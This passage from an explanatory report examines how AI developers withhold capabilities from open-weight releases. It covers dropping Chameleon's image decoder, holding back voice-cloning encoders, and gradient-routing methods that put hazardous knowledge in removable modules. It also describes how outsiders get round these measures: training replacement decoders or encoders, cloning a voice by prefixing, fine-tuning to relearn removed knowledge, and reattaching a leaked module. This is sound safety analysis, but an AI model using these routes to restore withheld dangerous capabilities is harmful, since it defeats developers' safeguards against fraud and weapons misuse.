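If the release had left out the decoder, a repaired Chameleon would have produced a grid of 1,024 code numbers instead of a picture. This would have stopped anyone who only knew how to run published software, and Anole's four chip-hours would not have been enough to generate pictures. But the release had to include the encoder, because the model needs it to read images. An outsider could run the encoder on ordinary pictures to make as many matching pairs of pictures and codes as they wanted, then train a new decoder on those pairs. Training such a decoder is a standard problem in image compression and doesn't involve the language model.

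Training a replacement decoder would probably have cost much more than Anole did, but it would have been within reach of a university laboratory. Meta's download used one image tokenizer for both model sizes, so a single replacement decoder would have served both. The new decoder might have drawn textures slightly differently from Meta's, but this would matter little for most kinds of misuse. Withholding both the decoder and the output rows would have been the strongest option that kept image reading. An outsider would then have had to restore both, though each would have been a modest job.

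Leaving out the encoder as well would be a much bigger obstacle for outsiders. The image codes would be 8,192 arbitrary symbols, and outsiders would have to infer their meaning from how the backbone uses them, without any examples to check against. But the model could not read images either, so Meta would in effect have published a text model.

Image generation is hard to withhold when a model uses the same codes to read and generate images. A developer who plans to release image reading but not image generation could avoid this by using separate encoders, as Janus does. The released encoder would then produce no examples of the codes used for generation. The shared backbone would still retain some of the skill, and an outsider might teach it to output a different set of codes, but this would take more training than restoring a table of weights.

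A developer can also train the backbone to read images without ever training it to predict them. The backbone would then learn to recognise a camel but not to generate a picture of one, so there would be no finished image generator to withhold. This approach would sacrifice the free mixing of text and images that attracts some designers to early fusion.

### Natively multimodal open models in 2026

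Developers now often call a model "natively multimodal" if it learned from several kinds of data during its main training. Readers cannot tell from the phrase what the model can produce.

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, for example, accepts text, images and audio but generates only text, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists the same inputs and output for the smaller version that followed two weeks later. The company introduces both as models for coding assistants, chatbots and similar applications, where text is the natural output, and doesn't present the lack of image or sound output there as a safety measure. In the launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), it writes that the "full weights" are available, which suggests that it did not hold back a finished output part.

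The architecture fits this reading, at least for images. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4* page, a patch encoder maps images and video into the same hidden space as the text. Chameleon represents images as tokens that its backbone can both read and generate, but a patch encoder of this kind only handles input. Removing it would leave a text model. Unlike Llama 3.2 Vision's text model, which image training left unchanged, Inkling's backbone was also trained on images.

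Audio is less clear, because Inkling receives it as discrete tokens. The backbone could have a latent ability to generate sound, much as Chameleon had one for images, but only if it was also trained to predict the next audio token. The model's listed inputs and outputs would be the same either way, so anyone judging the release would need to know whether audio tokens counted towards the training loss.

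Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the company's newest open-weight model, a natively multimodal model with 816 billion parameters built for coding and long agentic tasks. In one of Meta's tests, it went through video footage frame by frame to find the best moments, so it evidently accepts images as input. The announcement does not list the model's output types or explain why any were included or excluded.

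Muse Spark Open probably outputs only text, since Meta offers a separate model, Muse Image, for generating media. If Meta never trained Muse Spark Open to produce images, outsiders would have to train it to do so themselves. If Meta did train it to produce images and then removed the output layer, the Chameleon case suggests that most of the ability is still in the released weights.

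## Withholding the voice encoder in open speech models

Copying a voice is one of the easier capabilities to separate from the rest of a model. To imitate a particular person, a text-to-speech model needs a recording of them in a form it can use, and a small, separate encoder usually converts the recording. ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral have each published a speech model without that encoder. A convincing copy of someone's voice can help a criminal make fraudulent calls or fake a recording of a politician, but most uses of synthetic speech don't require imitating a particular person.

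### How a speech model copies a voice

Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe each stage of Mistral's model. Suppose a user gives the complete model ten seconds of someone talking and a new sentence to speak:

1. The encoder divides the recording into 125 frames of 80 milliseconds and turns each frame into 37 codes. One "semantic" code, with 8,192 possible values, mostly represents what the person is saying. The other 36 "acoustic" codes, with 21 possible values each, represent how it sounds.
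2. The backbone receives these codes, followed by the text of the new sentence.
3. For each frame of new speech, the backbone predicts a semantic code. A smaller network, the acoustic transformer, uses the backbone's hidden state to produce the 36 acoustic codes.
4. The decoder turns the new codes into sound.

The encoder and decoder together form a codec. The codes for the ten-second recording take up about 2.7 kilobytes, compared with 480 kilobytes for the raw sound at 16 bits per sample.

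A few codes are enough to make the words clear, but making the speaker recognisable takes more, because much of a speaker's identity is in the finer codes. Liu and colleagues passed recordings through Mimi, an earlier codec from Kyutai. Speaker similarity to the originals was 0.672 with eight codes per frame and 0.902 with 32. A transcription program's error rate changed much less, from 11.75% to 10.25%.

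The backbone learned to use these codes during pretraining. Each training example contained a reference recording, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording itself. The loss was computed only on the second recording, so the model had to learn to speak new words in the reference voice. Post-training changed speaker similarity by no more than 0.01. The released backbone and acoustic transformer can therefore already copy a voice, and the encoder only supplies the codes.

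The whole process can be written as:

speech = D(B(E(r), t))

Here r is the recording, t is the text, E is the encoder, B is the backbone with its acoustic transformer, and D is the decoder. E(r) doesn't depend on the text, so a developer can run the encoder once on a recording of an actor, save the result, and publish it with B and D. Anyone can then make that actor's voice read any text. Someone with a recording of a different person can't compute E(r) without the encoder, so they can't use that voice.

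Kyutai's TTS 1.6B instead generates speech using a precomputed embedding, a set of numbers that describes the voice. In Kyutai's later Pocket TTS, a stored voice is the model's internal state after it has processed a recording, according to *phoonnx pocket tts*, a community conversion of the model. With either model, a saved file can replace both the recording and the step that processes it.

### Three releases without an encoder

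| Release | Part left out | Reason given | What users got instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 (ByteDance, March 2025) | Encoder of the codec | "Security issues" | Stored voices, and new ones on request after a review |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B (July 2025) | Voice embedding model | Consent and preventing abuse | Hundreds of stored voices, and a voice-donation scheme |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral, March 2026) | Encoder half of the codec | None | 20 stored voices, and custom voices through Mistral's own service |

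ByteDance let users of MegaTTS 3 upload clips of up to 24 seconds to a request queue. It promised to check each clip for safety issues before adding the encoded voice to a public folder. This let the range of voices grow while a reviewer controlled which ones were added. But a reviewer who hears an unfamiliar voice can't easily tell whether the speaker agreed to its use, and anyone can use a voice once it is in the folder. ByteDance described the project as mainly academic. It also planned to publish encoded voices for common speech benchmarks, which would let researchers test the model without the encoder.

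Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, withheld its voice embedding model "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". It preferred this to a watermark, which it considered too easy to remove. With the embedding model, ten seconds of audio are enough to reproduce a person's voice, intonation and mannerisms, as well as the quality of the recording.

Instead of the embedding model, Kyutai published stored voices from speech datasets and from volunteers. The donation scheme ran from June 2025 to February 2026 and accepted 228 of 374 submissions. Under the *Terms of Use*, donors had to grant Kyutai a perpetual licence to publish both the recording and its embedding. Kyutai released the donated voices under CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. In its *Privacy Policy*, it warned people not to consent to publication if they would object to others replicating their voice.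 Kyutai offered to delete a voice from its own datasets on request, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded.

Donation was therefore a poor option for someone who wanted to keep their voice private, such as a patient about to lose the ability to speak. Kyutai didn't apply the consent rule to every stored voice. It included one from a 1940 recording of Charles de Gaulle because it assumed the recording was in the public domain.

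Voxtral TTS is larger, with a backbone of 3.4 billion parameters, an acoustic transformer of 390 million and a codec of 300 million, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The codec's encoder and decoder mirror each other, so the missing encoder probably has about 150 million parameters, less than 4% of the total. The files in Mistral's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* total 8.04 gigabytes. The weights take up 8 gigabytes, and the stored voices and other small files take up the remaining 40 megabytes or so.

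The public software for running Voxtral TTS still includes the steps for copying a voice. According to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to one such program, a user who supplies a reference recording gets an error message about encoder weights "not available in the open-source checkpoint".

Readers could easily miss that the release was incomplete. VentureBeat reported at launch that Mistral was releasing "the full model weights". Liu and colleagues also write that they release the model weights, and the main text of their paper doesn't mention the missing encoder. They report that listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial model, in 68.4% of voice-cloning comparisons, a result nobody could reproduce with the download alone.

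### What users objected to

In the Hugging Face thread *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc asked ByteDance to publish the encoder, arguing that withholding it stopped people from fully using, studying and contributing to the model. This is fair, especially for researchers who want to study how the model represents speakers. twpc also argued that a full release would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. But ByteDance's review of uploaded clips suggests that by "security issues" it meant misuse. If so, the community has no bug to fix, because an impersonator needs an encoder that works as intended. ByteDance did not reply in the thread.

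Voxtral TTS drew similar complaints. According to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, developers on Reddit criticised the lack of full voice customization and the licence, which rules out commercial use. Mistral had allowed commercial use of earlier Voxtral models.

According to Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the model inherits its non-commercial licence from the stored voices, some of which come from datasets with that restriction. On this account, the voices that replaced the encoder also limited what businesses could do with the model. Mistral sends users who want custom voices to its AI Studio, where they can record their own, and charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters for speech through its API. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told VentureBeat that the company was willing to give enterprises the weights and help them customize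 the models.

This makes a commercial motive for withholding the encoder at least as likely as a safety one. A company could have both motives, since hosting voice cloning lets it watch for misuse and close accounts. The motive doesn't change how hard the encoder is to replace, but a developer who withholds it mainly to sell access has less reason to test whether outsiders could replace it.

Stored voices also restrict the emotional tones a model can speak in. Voxtral TTS takes its tone partly from the reference recording, so Liu and colleagues made it sound angry or cheerful by supplying a different clip of the same speaker. Someone with only the downloaded model can only use the tones Mistral has stored. Kyutai eased this slightly by publishing embeddings of two speakers in a range of emotions.

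### Imitating a voice by continuing a recording

Kyutai also published a smaller English text-to-speech model, trained on public datasets, mainly so that researchers could compare it fairly with other systems. Kyutai writes that this model can clone a voice "through prefixing", which means that the user supplies a recording and the model treats it as the start of its own output. The model predicts the next piece of audio, and because people rarely change voice in the middle of a recording, it continues in the same voice.

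A short reference recording is a common way to set a speech model's voice. The spoken-dialogue system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) starts each sequence with such a recording and its transcript, and Voxtral TTS works in much the same way.

Prefixing is a second way to clone a voice, and it doesn't use a voice embedding model. It still requires an encoder to turn the recording into codes, but Kyutai's models use Mimi, and Kyutai has published both Mimi's encoder and its decoder. Mistral built a new codec for Voxtral TTS and withheld the encoder, so prefixing would also require the withheld encoder. Developers who plan to withhold voice cloning need to check whether any public component produces codes that their model accepts, and whether the model picks up a voice from preceding audio.

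Kyutai knew about this route in the smaller model and judged that the model "seems safe" to publish. Its speaker-similarity score was 74.9%, compared with 80.9% for the main model. Such scores typically come from a separate speaker-recognition network that converts the original and generated speech to lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Kyutai argued that 74.9% was in line with existing systems such as CSM, an open-weight model from Sesame.

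That is a reasonable argument about how much the release added to what people could already do, but it doesn't show the copies were harmless. Nobody can infer from a six-point gap how many relatives or bank employees a copied voice would deceive, and even a weak copy might be good enough over a bad telephone line.

Kyutai's own comparison of speech models suggests that the same argument could have applied to English voice cloning with TTS 1.6B, since a competing model already scored higher. On 15 English news articles, TTS 1.6B scored 77.1% for speaker similarity and CSM scored 82.5%. In French, Kyutai's model scored 78.7%, against 63.8% for the best of the other systems it tested, so withholding the embedding model probably restricted French-speaking impersonators more than English-speaking ones. These scores come from a different test than the 74.9% and 80.9%, so the two sets can't be compared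 directly.

### How hard a voice encoder is to replace

Outsiders have produced substitutes for missing voice encoders, which is unsurprising because the encoders are compact and the methods behind them are largely public. Turning speech into codes is a standard research problem, and many laboratories have published complete codecs. ByteDance says it based the MegaTTS 3 codec mainly on WavTokenizer, a published design. Liu and colleagues give the number of layers, the dimensions and the training objective of Voxtral's codec.

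A replacement encoder can differ from the original as long as the released backbone interprets its codes as roughly the right voice. The part of the system that is expensive to train is already in the download. For TTS 1.6B, Kyutai trained that part on 2.5 million hours of audio.

The Chameleon release had a similar weakness, since a small repair restored image output that the backbone had already learned. Voice encoders are arguably a better candidate for withholding, because the model can still read text aloud without one, whereas Chameleon's image encoder also served a purpose that Meta wanted to keep. But this advantage doesn't make a withheld voice encoder harder to rebuild.

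Withholding the encoder still stops people who only know how to run published software, and it may delay others for weeks or months. That delay matters less when they can use another model instead, and open models such as Qwen3-TTS, which Willison tried in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, include voice cloning. Withholding an encoder is more useful when the developer's model copies voices much better than other available models, or works in a language those models handle badly.

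### Why Kyutai released cloning with Pocket TTS

In January 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a model with only 100 million parameters that runs on an ordinary laptop processor. This time it included voice cloning, but only in a gated version. To download the weights, people have to share their contact information and accept conditions that forbid impersonation or cloning without "explicit and lawful consent", according to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*. A second version, "pocket-tts-without-voice-cloning", comes with stored voices and can be downloaded without these steps.

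Pocket TTS marked a substantial change of policy, because Kyutai asks its users to promise that they have consent, whereas six months earlier it had tried to ensure consent by withholding the voice encoder. Kyutai hasn't extended the change to the older model, whose voice repository still labels the instructions for computing embeddings as intended for Kyutai's developers.

Kyutai's documentation for Pocket TTS lists voice cloning as a main feature but doesn't explain why the policy changed. Competition is a plausible reason. Other open models could already clone English voices, so Kyutai's restriction made its own model less attractive and prevented less harm than it would have without those alternatives. However, Kyutai's test results show that such models already existed in July 2025, so competition can't be the whole explanation unless Kyutai came to give it more weight.

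Another likely reason is that cloning is more useful when it runs on the user's own machine. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with ALS, a disease that can take away the ability to speak, who could save their voice in a private file on a laptop. The donation scheme could not offer this privacy because it made every accepted voice public. Kyutai was evidently interested in such users, since in February 2026 it put a demonstration of Invincible Voice, a dialogue assistant for people with ALS, online.

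Publishing a version without cloning alongside the complete one lets a company that needs only a few standard voices for an app avoid distributing a tool for impersonation. Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection has shown 35,800 downloads of the version without cloning and 32,600 of the gated one. Many users evidently didn't need cloning or didn't want to fill in the access form, although the counts include automated downloads.

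The form gives Kyutai a record of who downloaded the weights and a basis for complaint if someone breaks the conditions. It is a very weak technical barrier, because someone who intends to commit fraud can give false details and accept the conditions, and Kyutai can't see what happens on their computer afterwards. A person without technical skills used to have to find a substitute encoder to clone voices, and now only has to fill in a form.

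The conditions also seem hard to enforce even among developers who work publicly. In its documentation, Kyutai lists projects that use Pocket TTS. One of them, Sonorus, lets players of the video game Hogwarts Legacy talk to any named character "with their original voice". Those voices belong to actors, and Kyutai doesn't mention in the list whether they agreed to this use.

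## Training a model so that hazardous knowledge sits in a removable part

Ordinary pretraining spreads knowledge of a subject such as virology through the backbone, so developers cannot leave it out of a release as they can a voice encoder, which is built as a separate part. A developer who plans ahead can instead arrange pretraining so that text on a hazardous subject trains only a small, known set of parameters. Deleting that set before release should then remove most of the knowledge.

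### Gradient routing

During ordinary training, a program computes a gradient for every parameter, which describes how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on how the developer has labelled the text. In simplified form:

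change in a parameter = −(learning rate × mask × gradient)

The text updates a parameter as usual if its mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its mask is 0. The whole model can still help predict the text, because the mask only affects which parameters learn from it.

In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They used pictures of 0–4 to train only one half of this code and pictures of 5–9 to train only the other half. A second network given only the 5–9 half could redraw those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

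For language models, they used a procedure with three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On text labelled as the target subject, reduce how much the original neurons in those layers learn, so that the new ones do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

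Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data removed knowledge of forests most durably. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, though the model also became worse at other stories.

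Cloud and colleagues got less clear results in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology papers and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was at least as great outside biology. They then repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two biology papers. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, which means that some of the initial effect, though less than half, was specific to biology.

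### Why unlabelled text can still train the right part

A developer who can label hazardous text could also delete it before training. The main reason to use gradient routing instead is that labels are never complete. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it, but with gradient routing much of that knowledge may still end up in the removable part.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Training on labelled virology papers first gives the reserved neurons features that help predict virology in general. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those neurons are active and already predict much of it correctly. This leaves less error to correct, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the model.

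In one experiment, the researchers routed the token "California" to a single number in the hidden states. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Absorption seems to depend on the reserved neurons being active while the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own module and runs only one module per layer at a time. DEMix's general module processed unlabelled forest stories alone, so it learned about forests. Deleting the forest module then had no useful effect unless every story had a label.

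Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in their model trained on English and Spanish stories. They turned off all masking and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each set of parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger relative changes in the parameters reserved for Spanish than English stories did. The remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

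### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, is a stricter version of gradient routing. The developer reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer before training and sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved parameters while the model predicts | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active | Only the reserved ones |
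| Confidently labelled as harmless | Set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Active | All |

During training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero on harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently. The zeros contain no information, so publishing them has the same effect as withholding the original parameters.

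Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed back through the layers, which also changes the signal that other parameters receive. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard the unwanted ones, which made training far more efficient. In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues' method finished with losses that a model trained on lightly filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

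That experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, served as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They relied on Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, which miss any biology in articles about other subjects.

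They compared the resulting model with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows each model's compute penalty, which is the share of an unfiltered model's training that could be skipped while still matching that model's loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

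| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |

The negative penalties occur because the filtered models used the same total computation on fewer subjects and learned those subjects better. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. It reduced training efficiency on general subjects by about 5%, which would be expensive in a large pretraining run.

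The last column shows how much biology text the altered models needed before they matched an unfiltered model. The model altered with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on the target subject, needed only 13 million tokens. The masked model needed 92 million, about two thirds of all the biology in the training set, so relearning the subject took not much less text than learning it the first time.

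Some of this resistance was weaker than it looks. Shilov and colleagues also stopped training the filtered models early, when they were about as good at general subjects as the masked model, and fine-tuned them in the same way. The masked model recovered biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, though the two later converged. Part of the masked model's biology knowledge had apparently survived in a form that was easy to restore.

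The labels matter less when the target is easy to recognise. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained without any, while a model trained on filtered data that still contained the same 1% was noticeably better at it. However, the masked model's English was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

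### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland and colleagues published a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, in July 2026. They add small modules beside the main MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive subject, instead of reserving part of the existing network. For an input h, the layer computes:

output = core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + m₃ × nuclear(h) + m₄ × Lisp(h)

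Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router, so the label on the text decides which module runs during training:

- On general text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, and the shared parameters learn half the time.
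- On unlabelled text, which appears only in a separate experiment, everything runs and learns.

The main test used a core of about 800 million parameters and modules of 49 million each. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and each of the four subjects had about 40 million tokens. The virology and nuclear physics data came from research papers, and the cybersecurity data came from papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. The fourth subject was Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, which represented specialised code a company might want to keep private.

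Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the target subject as uncertain as possible. They also tested a branching method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each sensitive subject. At 800 million parameters, GRAM and branching both gave results close to those of filtering. MaxEnt looked effective at first, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost capability.

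They give exact scores for a smaller experiment on children's stories, in which four story topics took the place of the dangerous subjects. These are compute ratios, so 1 means as good as an ordinary model:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
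| Branching with LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even models trained on filtered data score well above zero on the removed topics, so the most informative comparison is between GRAM and filtering. Their scores are within the margin of error of each other, so a model that learned a topic and then lost the module for it behaves much like one never trained on the topic.

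The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models and the four realistic subjects. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and branching, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. GRAM's result required shrinking the modules to about an eighth of their usual size, so a developer might need to retune the design to suit the quality of its labels.

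Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. Removal was more complete in larger models, both for filtering and for GRAM. They suggest that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which it can do from any text. In their explanation, a large model has already learned that and gains more from the specialised documents, so it loses more without them.

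The larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but this trend is less reassuring because the test became much weaker relative to what the models had missed. Every model was fine-tuned on about half a million tokens of target text. This was roughly a fifth of the text that an ordinary model with 50 million parameters would have seen on the subject, but only about 0.2% at 5 billion parameters. In chess experiments by Marosi and Antal, by contrast, more advanced models needed proportionally less data to regain a missing skill.

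### Harmless knowledge that goes, hazardous knowledge that stays

Absorption affects harmless knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge. Neurons that learn to predict papers on dangerous viruses will also help predict papers on vaccines. If they do so well enough, the rest of the model may never learn about vaccines properly, and deleting the neurons will remove that knowledge too.

The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science is the best available measurement of this, though not all of it comes from absorption. The weak filter produced a 7% penalty on the same subjects just by removing biology articles, which contain some useful chemistry and medicine. Most of the remaining 31 points are probably knowledge that was removed with the reserved parameters, or that the rest of the model learned less efficiently because of the masking.

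Roland and colleagues measured only the average effect on general text. That text includes web pages, code and papers on every subject, so a serious loss in ordinary microbiology would barely change the average. Their token-by-token examples hint at such a loss. When they removed the virology module, the model became worse at predicting "viral" and "latency" in a sentence about herpes, but also "expression", a common term in molecular biology.

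The rest of the model, called the core, can also come to depend on the modules, so Roland and colleagues switch on a random module during only some of the general batches. In the story experiment, the core's score with all the modules removed was about 0.93 at moderate settings, but it fell to 0.79 when they switched on a module in every general batch.

Hazardous knowledge can also leak into the parameters that the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues measure this by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to become as good at it as the masked model is after its reserved parameters are gone:

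leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. The masked model ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. In the largest bilingual model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%, even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

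These figures may be too low because Shilov and colleagues did not apply their usual correction for extremely low word probabilities here. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than one branch of biology is from another.

In GRAM, the developer can choose how much leakage to accept by changing how often the shared parameters learn from sensitive text. Roland and colleagues tested the full range in their story experiment. When the shared parameters never learned from sensitive text, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics, but it also got worse at everything it was meant to keep, scoring 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on retained topics. When they always learned from it, the model scored 0.97 on general stories and 1.04 on retained topics. However, it also scored 0.89 on removed topics, and a little fine-tuning raised that to 0.97, so it had kept almost all of the knowledge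 that was supposed to be removed. A developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to move towards the second setting, and an outsider couldn't tell from the published weights alone whether they had.

### One training run for two groups of users

Data filtering is simpler than either method. O'Brien and colleagues searched documents for suspicious terms and passed those with at least two to a small classifier. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stricter version skipped the classifier during pretraining and removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, 8.42% of the total. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but scores on subjects other than biology did not drop noticeably.

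Filtering becomes expensive when a developer wants more than one version of a model. Suppose a company wants to give vetted vaccine researchers a model that knows virology and publish one that doesn't. Filtering would require it to pretrain two models, but with a removable module it can train once, keep the module for the researchers and publish the rest. Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects. When Roland and colleagues compared the methods for five versions, filtering cost five times as much as GRAM.

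This saving doesn't help a developer who only wants to publish the reduced model, since filtering also takes a single run. A developer who wants both versions could instead use the branching method, which never trains the public model on text that the filter catches. GRAM works better than branching when labels are missing, and several of its modules work well together, whereas combining LoRA adapters usually made the model worse.

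Selective gradient masking was less successful at producing a version for trusted users. With the settings that gave the best removal, the complete model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because the reserved parameters were too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. Looser settings reduced the penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved parameters then raised it to 88%, somewhat less than filtering achieved. There appears to be a trade-off between strong separation and a useful expert model, at least at this size.

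Unlike filtering alone, a removable module also creates a file that developers must protect. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module up from 0 to 1 smoothly restored the model's knowledge of its subject, with virology reaching about 0.98 of an ordinary model's level. If the withheld module were stolen or leaked, anyone who had it and the matching public release could restore that knowledge without any training.

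### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

The methods so far require the developer to start pretraining again. Jin and colleagues try to avoid this by adding removable experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model. They copy existing experts to make the new ones, then weaken the originals and continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the originals. Extra terms in the loss push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.

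Deleting the copies leaves some hazardous knowledge in the original experts and in parameters that this training never changes. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a light round of RMU to the remaining weights. The final model thus combines withholding with suppression, and the suppressed knowledge may be easier to recover than the deleted knowledge.

The complete procedure lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training, the score rose to 42.8%, while that of a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

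This is a large difference, but it seems to apply to the developer's own post-training rather than to an attack. Jin and colleagues reattach the removable experts before post-training and delete them again after it, so the experts can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The training data was also ordinary, whereas an adversary would choose text about biology.

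### Scale, labels and reasoning

Nobody has shown that removable modules work in a model as large as the ones developers now publish. The largest model that Roland and colleagues pretrained had 5 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of Inkling's size, and they trained it only once. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on larger models, with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Those experiments shaped how existing models behave, which is a different problem from controlling where a model stores knowledge during pretraining.

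Roland and colleagues did not post-train their models into assistants, and they note that doing so could either strengthen or weaken the separation. A company would need to know which before using the method in a full pretraining run.

Labels remain a problem even with absorption. The developer has to decide which subjects are hazardous before pretraining starts, so there will be no module for a concern that emerges later. The developer also needs enough correctly labelled text to establish the module, and a topic that experts can't define precisely will be hard to label.

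Better labels could make gradient routing less necessary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they can remove a medical sentence from an article about something else and keep the rest. They tested this on medical knowledge, using models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000, while removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. They also found that weak classifiers could still work well if they flagged tokens more aggressively. They did not compare their method directly with gradient routing, so it isn't clear which would do better with the same flawed labels.

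Some capabilities may not depend on specialised documents. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology contains much of what a person would need to know to make a biological weapon. They hope that gradient routing can remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that losing some legitimate biology may be unavoidable. Thinking Machines similarly warns that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly.

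Cybersecurity knowledge looks especially difficult to confine to a removable module. Roland and colleagues trained their module on security research papers, but finding a flaw in a program depends largely on reading code carefully, which their core model learned to do from billions of tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting security papers. They did not test whether it also became worse at finding vulnerabilities.

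A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a biology abstract along with each question, and the models answered well despite having learned little about the subject in training. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness. This weakness matters less when the information is hard to find, but a model that can search and reason well may need only a few documents to supply what it lacks.

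## Releasing the post-trained model and keeping the base model back

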